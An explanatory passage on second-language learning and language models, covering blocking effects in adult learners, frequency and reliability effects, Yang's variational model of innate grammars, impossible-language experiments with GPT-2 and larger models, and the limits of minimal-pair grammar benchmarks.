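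In one experiment, students learned that a fictional market rose whenever stock A rose, whereas stock B made no difference. They then saw the market rise whenever A and C rose together, and whenever B and D rose together. Students saw C and D rise with the market equally often. But on a scale from −100 to 100, they rated D a better predictor than C (77 compared with 31), because they had already learned to attribute the market's rises to A.

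Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule produces blocking. In each experience, the strength of a signal changes by:

> change in strength = a × b × (L − V)

Here, a is the salience of the signal, b is the importance of the outcome, L is the maximum strength, and V is the combined strength of the signals present. Suppose b and L are both 1, "yesterday" has a salience of 0.5, and -ed has a salience of 0.1. A learner who knows neither signal hears "yesterday I walked". "Yesterday" gains 0.5 and -ed gains 0.1, so together they can gain only 0.4 more. The next time, they gain 0.2 and 0.04. If the learner only ever hears them together, "yesterday" will end up with a strength of about 0.83 and -ed with about 0.17.

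If the learner already relies fully on "yesterday", because it matches a word in their first language, V is 1 and -ed gains nothing, however often the sentence recurs. The ending can gain strength only from sentences such as "I walked", which have no other sign of past time. Children have this problem less because they learn words like "yesterday" quite late.

Ellis and Sagarra (2011), in *Learned Attention in Adult Language Acquisition*, tested this idea by teaching a little Latin to 50 English speakers who had never studied it:

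1. One group learned the adverbs *hodie* ("today") and *heri* ("yesterday"). Another learned present and past verb forms, such as *cogito* ("I think") and *cogitavi* ("I thought"). A control group skipped this step.
2. Everyone read 18 short sentences, twice each, and learned whether they referred to the past, present or future. Each sentence signaled the time twice, as in *heri cogitavi* ("yesterday I thought").
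3. Everyone rated the time of single words and of all combinations, including contradictory ones like "yesterday I think", on a scale from past to future.

The ratings of contradictory sentences show which signal people followed. The table gives each signal's weight in predicting a group's ratings. Ellis and Sagarra published the earlier version of the experiment in 2010, with one verb form for each tense. The 2011 version had three forms for each tense, for "I", "you" and "he".

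| Learned first | Adverb weight, 2010 | Verb weight, 2010 | Adverb weight, 2011 | Verb weight, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Verbs | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

In the 2011 version, people who started with adverbs ignored the verb endings entirely. Even the control group mostly ignored the endings when there were nine to learn instead of three, although endings appeared in the sentences as often as adverbs. The groups also rated sentences about the future differently, even though nobody had seen any in the first step, so they had learned to attend to a type of signal as well as to particular words.

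Learners' first languages had a similar effect. Among learners who had no first step, speakers of Chinese, which has no tense endings, gave the Latin endings a weight of −0.02. English speakers gave them 0.17, Russian speakers 0.22 and Spanish speakers 0.41, in line with how much their languages rely on verb endings to show tense.

*Revisiting Blocking Effects in Second Language Learning* (McManus and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2010 experiment with the original materials and procedure, with mixed results. Learning verbs first did not lead people to rely on verbs afterward. FORRT's *The Bounds of Adult Language Acquisition*, an entry in a database of replications, also classifies the result as mixed and lists one success, the 2011 study by the original researchers. The 2010 experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it once was that whichever signal people learn first blocks the other.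 However, the failure concerned verb training, whereas Ellis set out to explain why learners rely on adverbs and neglect endings.

The Latin experiments cover less than an hour of learning, but a study of 120 intermediate and advanced learners of Spanish supports the same conclusion. Eye-tracking showed that Romanian speakers, whose language has many verb endings, looked longer at Spanish verbs than English speakers did.

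In later Latin experiments, learners paid more attention to verb endings after a short grammar lesson, after practice on verbs alone, or when the endings appeared in bold red type. The grammar lesson worked best, and making the endings stand out helped readers but not listeners. Ellis concludes that learners usually need to notice an ending consciously before repetition helps much, and that they then need a lot of repetition.

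### Why "arrived" is easier than "liked"

Learners use the same ending more accurately on some words than on others. Murakami and Ellis (2022), in *Effects of Availability, Contingency, and Formulaicity*, studied this in a large collection of writing by students at an online English school. They used texts that teachers had corrected, so a program could find where each ending was required and whether the student had supplied it. This gave them more than 110,000 cases for each of four endings: past -ed, -ing, verbal -s and plural -s.

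They measured the frequency of each inflected word and its reliability, which is the share of a word's uses that take that form. In a large collection of American English, the verb "arrive" occurs 99,819 times in all its forms, and 56,458 of these are "arrived", so the reliability of "arrived" is 0.57. "Decided" and "depends" are also reliable forms, while "liked" and "sees" are not.

Learners were more accurate with more reliable forms for all four endings. A one-standard-deviation increase in reliability went with a 5.5% gain in accuracy for verbal -s but only 0.5% for -ing. Even small gains are notable because accuracy was already high. The frequency of the inflected word made a clear difference only for -ing and, among intermediate and advanced learners, for verbal -s.

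Meaning may explain part of this. People usually mention an arrival after it has happened, so "arrive" suits the past tense, whereas liking something usually continues. But the effect also appeared for plural nouns, where "inhabitants" is a reliable form and "worlds" is not, so the timing of events cannot fully explain it. Frequency may have had a weak effect because all the words were fairly common. A collection of American English is also only a rough guide to what students in Brazil or China have read and heard.

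The results also depend on the task. Guo and Ellis (2021) had Chinese learners of English listen to a sentence and, after a short delay, type it from memory. Reliability again improved accuracy, but so did the frequency of the inflected word and the frequency of the four-word string around it. Essay writers have time to think about grammar and correct themselves, which may hide effects that appear when they have to rely on memory.

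Frequency and reliability also affect how learners use sentence patterns. In a study by Ellis, O'Donnell and Römer, advanced learners whose first language was German, Spanish or Czech supplied the first verb that came to mind for frames such as "he ___ across the ...". They tended to choose verbs that are frequent in the pattern, closely tied to it and typical of it in meaning. Each factor contributed separately, which suggests that learners know more about a pattern than which verb they have met in it most often.

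### Frequent phrases

Two-year-olds repeat common strings like "a lot of noise" better than rare ones, and adults learning a second language also benefit from frequent phrases. Ellis, Simpson-Vlach and Maynard compared advanced learners of English with native speakers in three experiments on phrases common in academic English. They considered how often a phrase occurs and its mutual information, which measures how much more often its words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. For example, "and of the" is frequent because its words are common, while "ladies and gentlemen" has high mutual information.

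How well the learners processed a phrase depended mainly on its frequency, while for native speakers it depended mainly on mutual information. Learners may need many more encounters to distinguish words that belong together from words that are merely common. A phrase that native speakers treat as a unit could therefore remain hard for learners if it is rare.

### Training networks on two languages

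Researchers have also modeled second-language learning with neural networks. In one early experiment, adults learning an invented language at first produced frequent forms better than rare ones, whether regular or irregular. With practice, the advantage of frequency shrank for regular forms but remained for irregular ones. A simple network trained on the same material produced much the same pattern without a separate rule, although supporters of the dual-mechanism account had taken the pattern as evidence for one.

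Another early network simulated how people carry habits for interpreting sentences from their first language into their second. English speakers rely mainly on word order to work out who did what, while German speakers rely more on agreement and on which noun refers to something living. Ellis describes a German psychologist who had lived in the United States for thirty years and still interpreted simple English sentences in the German way. In studies, English and Dutch speakers gradually shifted toward the habits of their second language as their exposure to it increased, and the network reproduced this shift.

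More recently, researchers have trained language models on ordinary text. In *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023), Oba and colleagues trained models on French, German, Russian or Japanese and then on English. Training on a first language helped the models learn English grammar faster, and how much it helped depended on the first language. Earlier learning can therefore help a network, whereas blocking describes how it can hinder people.

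Aoyama and Schneider (2024), in *Modeling Nonnative Sentence Processing with L2 Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models, each on one of six first languages and then on English. The models' surprisal helped predict how long non-native readers spent on each English word, but the choice of the model's first language had no reliable effect. A model trained first on Japanese, for example, was not reliably better at predicting the reading times of Japanese speakers.

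Blocking may also be weaker in these models because they are trained to predict every piece of the text. An adult can tell from "yesterday" that "yesterday I walked" is about the past, and so can ignore the ending. But each time a model predicts "walk" where the text has "walked", the training program adjusts its weights.

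## Whether shared sensitivity to frequency means a shared way of learning

Children, second-language learners and language models all tend to learn frequent words before rare ones, so it is tempting to conclude that they learn alike. Written out, the argument goes:

1. People learning a language show frequency effects.
2. Neural language models show frequency effects.
3. The best explanation is that both learn by tracking statistical patterns in their input.
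4. Therefore people and language models learn language in the same way.

Another version ends with the claim that children need no innate grammar, since language models learn without one.

The claim that people and language models learn "in the same way" has a weak, a middle and a strong reading. The weak reading is only that the statistics of the input affect both learners, which adds almost nothing to the first two steps. On the middle reading, both also form abstractions from those statistics, as children do when they say "wugs" and as BERT did when it matched verbs to subjects in nonsense sentences. On the strong reading, both turn input into knowledge by the same mechanism. There is good evidence for the weak reading and some for the middle one, although people seem to generalize over types and GPT-J over tokens. The strong reading needs the third step, which fails if very different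 mechanisms would produce the same frequency effects.

### Three learners with the same frequency effect

A table that only counts words, and treats a word as known once it has occurred 1,000 times, would show a strong frequency effect without having any grammar. At 16,000 words a day, "the" would reach that count in about a day, while a word that makes up one in every 5,000 words would take about ten months.

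Now imagine a child who is born with several possible grammars and has to find out which one the neighbors use. Yang (2004), in *Universal Grammar, statistics or both?*, calls this the variational model. In an English-type grammar, for example, every sentence needs a subject, while a Chinese-type grammar lets speakers drop a subject that is already the topic of conversation. The child gives each grammar a probability, and does the following for every sentence:

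1. Pick a grammar at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. Try to analyze the sentence with it.
3. Raise that grammar's probability if it works, and lower it if it fails.

Yang (2018), in *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition*, gives the size of the change. If p is the probability of the grammar the child picked, q is the probability of its rival and γ (gamma) is the learning rate, then:

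> if the grammar works: new p = p + γq
>
> if it fails: new p = (1 − γ)p

Suppose both grammars start with a probability of 0.5 and γ is 0.1. The child hears "There is a toy on the floor", where "there" refers to nothing and is present only because English requires a subject. If the child picks the English-type grammar, it succeeds and its probability rises to 0.55. If the child picks the Chinese-type grammar, it fails and its probability drops to 0.45, which also raises the English-type grammar to 0.55. "I want a cookie" fits both grammars, so whichever one the child picks becomes more probable, and these changes cancel out on average.

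Only the telling sentences move the child toward English in the long run. If they make up a share c of the input, each sentence lowers the Chinese-type grammar's probability by γ × c × q on average. With an invented learning rate of 0.001, that probability halves about every 2,800 sentences if a quarter of the input is telling, and about every 58,000 if 1.2% is. So a child with innate grammars should also show frequency effects, and Yang reports that children do:

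| What the child has to learn | Telling sentences | Share of the input | Age of acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question words go first | Questions with "what", "where" and so on | 25% | Very early |
| French verbs come before adverbs | "Jean voit souvent Marie" ("Jean sees often Marie") | 7% | 1 year 8 months |
| English requires a subject | "There is a toy on the floor" | 1.2% | 3 years |
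| German and Dutch verbs come second | Sentences that start with the object | 1.2% | 3 years to 3 years 2 months |
| English does not repeat the question word in a long question | "Who do you think is right?" | 0.2% | After 4 years |

The order fits the model perfectly, but there are only five cases, and they differ in more than frequency. Children would probably learn long questions late even if parents asked them more often.

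The last learner needs only one clear exposure to each word, but has to wait longer for it if the word is rare.

All three learners take about ten times as long to learn something that is ten times as rare, so even a precise curve of learning time against frequency would not distinguish them. The counting table tracks only statistics, the child with innate grammars tracks statistics to choose among those grammars, and the last learner tracks none. The second version of the argument also fails, because one of the three learners with this curve has innate grammars.

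Frequency effects do count against some nativist theories. On "triggering" accounts, children set each innate option like a switch when they hear the right kind of sentence. Ambridge and colleagues point out that these accounts cannot explain why children keep more firmly to the usual word order with verbs they have heard often. Yang also rejects triggering, because children learning English stop dropping subjects gradually, whereas a switch would cause a sudden change.

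### Evidence that could tell the learners apart

On the crudest comparison, frequency accounts for 91 to 94% of the variation in models but 1% in children. This gap counts against the strong reading, but a small effect does not identify a mechanism. Any of the three learners would show a small effect if words also differed enough in some other way, such as how often their meaning is clear.

Interactions between frequency and other factors are more useful for comparing how learners learn than frequency effects alone. Frequency matters more for words that are easy to picture, which makes sense if children need clear exposures but not if they simply count words. Ambridge and colleagues describe another interaction, in experiments on the passive. Full passives ("the cup was broken by the dog") make up about 0.005% of sentences in one American sample of child-directed speech. Children who have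 just heard a passive become more likely to produce one, and in general the boost is larger for rare structures than for common ones. One explanation is that learners adjust more after something they did not expect. A table of word counts would add one whether or not a word was expected, but language models learn more from a surprising word because the training program makes larger adjustments after it. This similarity is more specific than a shared frequency effect, but it is not yet secure, since the study of Spanish nouns found no reliable sign that children learn faster from less predictable contexts.

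Whether frequency predicts the order in which children acquire relative clauses depends on what researchers count. In speech to English-learning children, clauses like "the boy that the girl chased" are more common than clauses like "the girl that chased the boy", yet children acquire the second type first, which seems to contradict a frequency account. Ambridge and colleagues reply that the more common type usually has a thing as its object and a pronoun as its subject, as in "the film I saw last night". When experimenters tested three- and four-year-olds on clauses like that, the disadvantage disappeared and sometimes reversed. This is good evidence that children track combinations of fairly abstract features, which a table of words cannot capture. However, researchers who can choose the level of counting after seeing the data can nearly always find one that fits.

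A learner who tracks statistics also needs a way to choose which statistics to track. Yang and a colleague tested this with a program that looked for words in 226,178 words of speech to children, cutting the stream wherever the transitional probability between syllables dipped. Only 41.6% of the words it found were real, and it found 23.3% of the actual words. The method needs words of several syllables, but in this speech a one-syllable word was followed by another 85% of the time. When the researchers added the assumption that a word has only one main stress, the figures rose to 73.5% and 71.2%. A program that used stress and remembered words, without transitional probabilities, did better still (81.5% and 90.1%).

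Yang treats the stress assumption as part of Universal Grammar. The simulation shows that the assumption helps, but not that it is innate. The program also received perfectly divided syllables and their stresses from a dictionary. The question hardly applies to language models, because engineers divide the text into pieces before training starts.

Children's errors can reveal more about how they learn than their correct sentences do. Children learning English leave out up to 30% of subjects, in sentences like "Want cookies" and "Where going?" Yang examined 120 questions in which a boy called Adam left out the subject. Of these, 114 began with a word like "where" or "how", and only six asked about an object, as "What want?" does. Adam asked 215 questions about objects and included the subject in 209 of them. Chinese has a similar restriction, since speakers can drop the subject after moving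 "tomorrow" to the front of a sentence but not after moving an object there. Yang concludes that Adam was sometimes using a Chinese-type grammar that nobody around him spoke. A theory that children store and shorten what they hear would have to explain why Adam shortened one kind of question but rarely the other. But these counts come from one child, and the two kinds of question differ in their verbs as well as their grammar.

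Learners might also differ in what they conclude from never hearing something. If the preemption and entrenchment accounts are right, children should quickly learn to avoid "I said her no", because "say" is among the most common verbs and adults always say "said no to her". Some children make the error anyway, which fits Yang's doubts about learning from sentences children never hear.

It is also hard to tell whether a child has a rule, because most possible word combinations never occur in any one sample of speech. One study found that children used only 20 to 40% of their nouns with both "a" and "the", which suggested that they were learning the combinations noun by noun. Yang calculated what this percentage would be under Zipf's law if a speaker combined articles and nouns freely. The calculation gave 33.7% for Adam's 780 nouns, where the real figure was 32.3%, and 26.5% for a large collection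 of adult writing, where the real figure was 25.2%. The signs of Nim, a chimpanzee taught sign language, were far less varied than a rule would produce. A low percentage alone is therefore not evidence against a rule, though a good match with the calculation does not prove that the child has one, since other kinds of learner might produce the same numbers.

### Language models as evidence about innate grammar

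The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they learn grammar from text without any innate grammatical principles. That year, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The New York Times* that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They argued that a system that could learn any language, including ones no child could learn, cannot explain why human languages are the way they are.

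The linguists Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied to Piantadosi that children learn from far less language than these models do, and that we can learn about as much about human language from the models as we can about bird flight from airplanes. They also argued that a scientific theory has to explain its subject, which accurate prediction alone doesn't do.

These positions partly concern different claims. If the nativist claim is that no learner could acquire grammar from examples without innate grammar, a single model that does so refutes it. If the claim is that children have innate grammar, a model is only indirect evidence, because children could have it even if a model can learn without it. The amount of data matters to both claims, because learning grammar from a trillion words does not show that 20 million would be enough.

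Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a middle position in a 2025 article that drew 25 commentaries. In their 2026 reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, they argue that language models do not replace linguistic theories but are relevant to them. They reject the inference that a system trained on strings of words can only know about strings, since children learn from sound and end up knowing much more than sounds. They also deny that the models are evidence against innate biases. In their view, the models' success suggests that the biases needed to learn a language may be soft preferences useful for many tasks, rather than strict limits specific to grammar.

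The commentator Philip Resnik asked readers to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and saw no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that studying the aliens would still be informative, just as dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark, even though sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins do it by echo. This is a good defense of research on language models, and Futrell and Mahowald do expect some mechanisms to converge. But sharks and dolphins find prey in different ways, so the example does not support the strong reading, that shared sensitivity to frequency means a shared way of learning.

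### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

The claim that models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones can be tested, and Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, did so. They altered the sentences of a collection of about 100 million English words and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. These are some of the changes, applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf":

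| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Put each sentence in a new random order |
| Fixed shuffle | Put all sentences of the same length in the same scrambled order |
| Reversal | Turned the sentence around: "bookshelf messy very his cleans He" |
| Counting rule | Moved the verb's ending four words on: "He clean his very messy bookshelf -s" |

Kallini and colleagues compared perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout training and random shuffles the highest, followed by fixed shuffles. Reversed sentences and counting rules came close to their English-like controls. The models learned the counting rule, but later and less well. The researchers think GPT-2 is biased toward languages in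 which words that help to predict each other are close together, a property they call information locality.

The random shuffle is weak evidence of a human-like bias. Five different words have 120 possible orders, so shuffling them can add up to 6.9 bits that no learner could predict. Reversals and fixed shuffles add nothing, because a learner who knew the rule could undo it. A perfect learner would reach the same perplexity on them as on English, so only these versions can show which word orders a model learns more easily.

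In their commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell make a similar objection. They argue that the hard languages were random or simply more complex, and that the models learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the original study with Kallini, reply that every altered version was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the results, since the differences were consistent but sometimes small.

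*Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) raises another objection. A constituent is a phrase that behaves as a unit, and linguists hold that the rules of human languages refer to such phrases and never to a count of words. But in the control for the counting rule, the ending came directly after the verb, and a model can learn that rule without learning anything about phrases.

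Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the method in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six alterations of each. The real language was easier for GPT-2 to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The results differed by alteration, however. Swapping neighboring words made eight of the nine languages harder, while full reversal and exchanging the first and third words each did so in only two. This fits a preference for keeping related words close together, which reversal doesn't disturb, but not a preference for human grammar.

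Ziv and colleagues also used Wikipedia text, split it into tokens differently and followed a different training schedule. They concede that such choices might reverse the result, but argue that a real difference in learnability should hold up under these changes. Other studies have had similarly mixed results, according to *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026). In one, models mostly learned a language more easily than altered versions of it, but had more difficulty learning some real languages than altered versions of others.

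Model size matters too. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on ordinary English:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (117 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second word first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |

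Within each family of models, the gap for the two reversible alterations was smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, while the gap for random shuffles was larger. This would be expected if larger models come closer to undoing the reversible alterations. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 to 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so the experiment resembles teaching a fluent reader of English to read it scrambled. It provides little evidence about which languages such a model would easily learn first.

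It is also unclear which languages people cannot learn. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that any ranking of impossible languages is arbitrary because linguists lack a solid theory of impossible grammar. Nobody could ethically raise a child on an impossible language, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes. In a 2003 experiment that Futrell and Mahowald cite, adults learned a version of Italian with impossible rules about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. Those adults already had a first language and may have solved the rules as puzzles. Still, until researchers have better evidence about people, a model's success at learning reversed English does not clearly show that the model is unlike humans.

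### Grammar tests that simple programs can pass

The middle reading requires evidence that a model can form grammatical abstractions from about as much language as a child hears. Researchers usually test for this with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Two common collections of these pairs are BLiMP, which has 67 kinds of pair, and Zorro, which has 23 and uses words that children know.

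*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) compared BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on child-directed speech, with two programs that only counted sequences of up to five items in the same data. One counted words and the other counted parts of speech. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 kinds of sentence pair in Zorro and on about a third of those in BLiMP. BabyBERTa was still better on average on Zorro, with 79% right against 63% and 58% for the two programs.

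The researchers then wrote rules by hand that ignored grammar. In one part of Zorro, the acceptable sentence was always the one with "the" as its third word from the end. Rules of this kind scored 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP. They scored so high because a program built the tests by filling slots in a few templates. A model that does well on such a test may be using grammar or only a shortcut, and we cannot tell which from its score.

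Instead, they recommend 519 types of sentence from a linguistics journal and a textbook, rated by many people. On these sentences, a program that counted three-word strings did about as well as the BabyBERTa models, though it had learned from 100 million words, many more than the version of BabyBERTa trained only on speech to children. The models' ratings also varied more than people's did among sentences with the same structure but different words. Across eight such sentences, the average standard deviation on a standardized scale was 0.29 for human ratings and 0.45 to 0.55 for the neural models.

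Some later tests are harder to pass with shortcuts. For example, programs that only counted short strings failed every item in Misra and Mahowald's test of "a beautiful five days". Futrell and Mahowald describe progress on the classic problem of turning statements into questions. To turn "The man who is tall can sing" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", from the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. In a 2018 study, networks that had learned to make questions from simpler examples adopted the wrong rule, based on word order. A 2025 study used the same examples with a more realistic training task, and its models adopted the right rule. This is evidence that a learner can arrive at a rule about phrases without being built to expect it, at least on a small artificial data set.

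A model that passes a test at the end of training may not have learned the way a child does. For example, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that the network that revived the past-tense debate in 2018 learned to add -ed from more than 3,000 verbs, whereas children learn the rule by about age three, when they know around 300 verbs. They recommend comparing models with children at each stage, on the same amount of input, because children learn some parts of grammar early and others, such as the English passive, years later.
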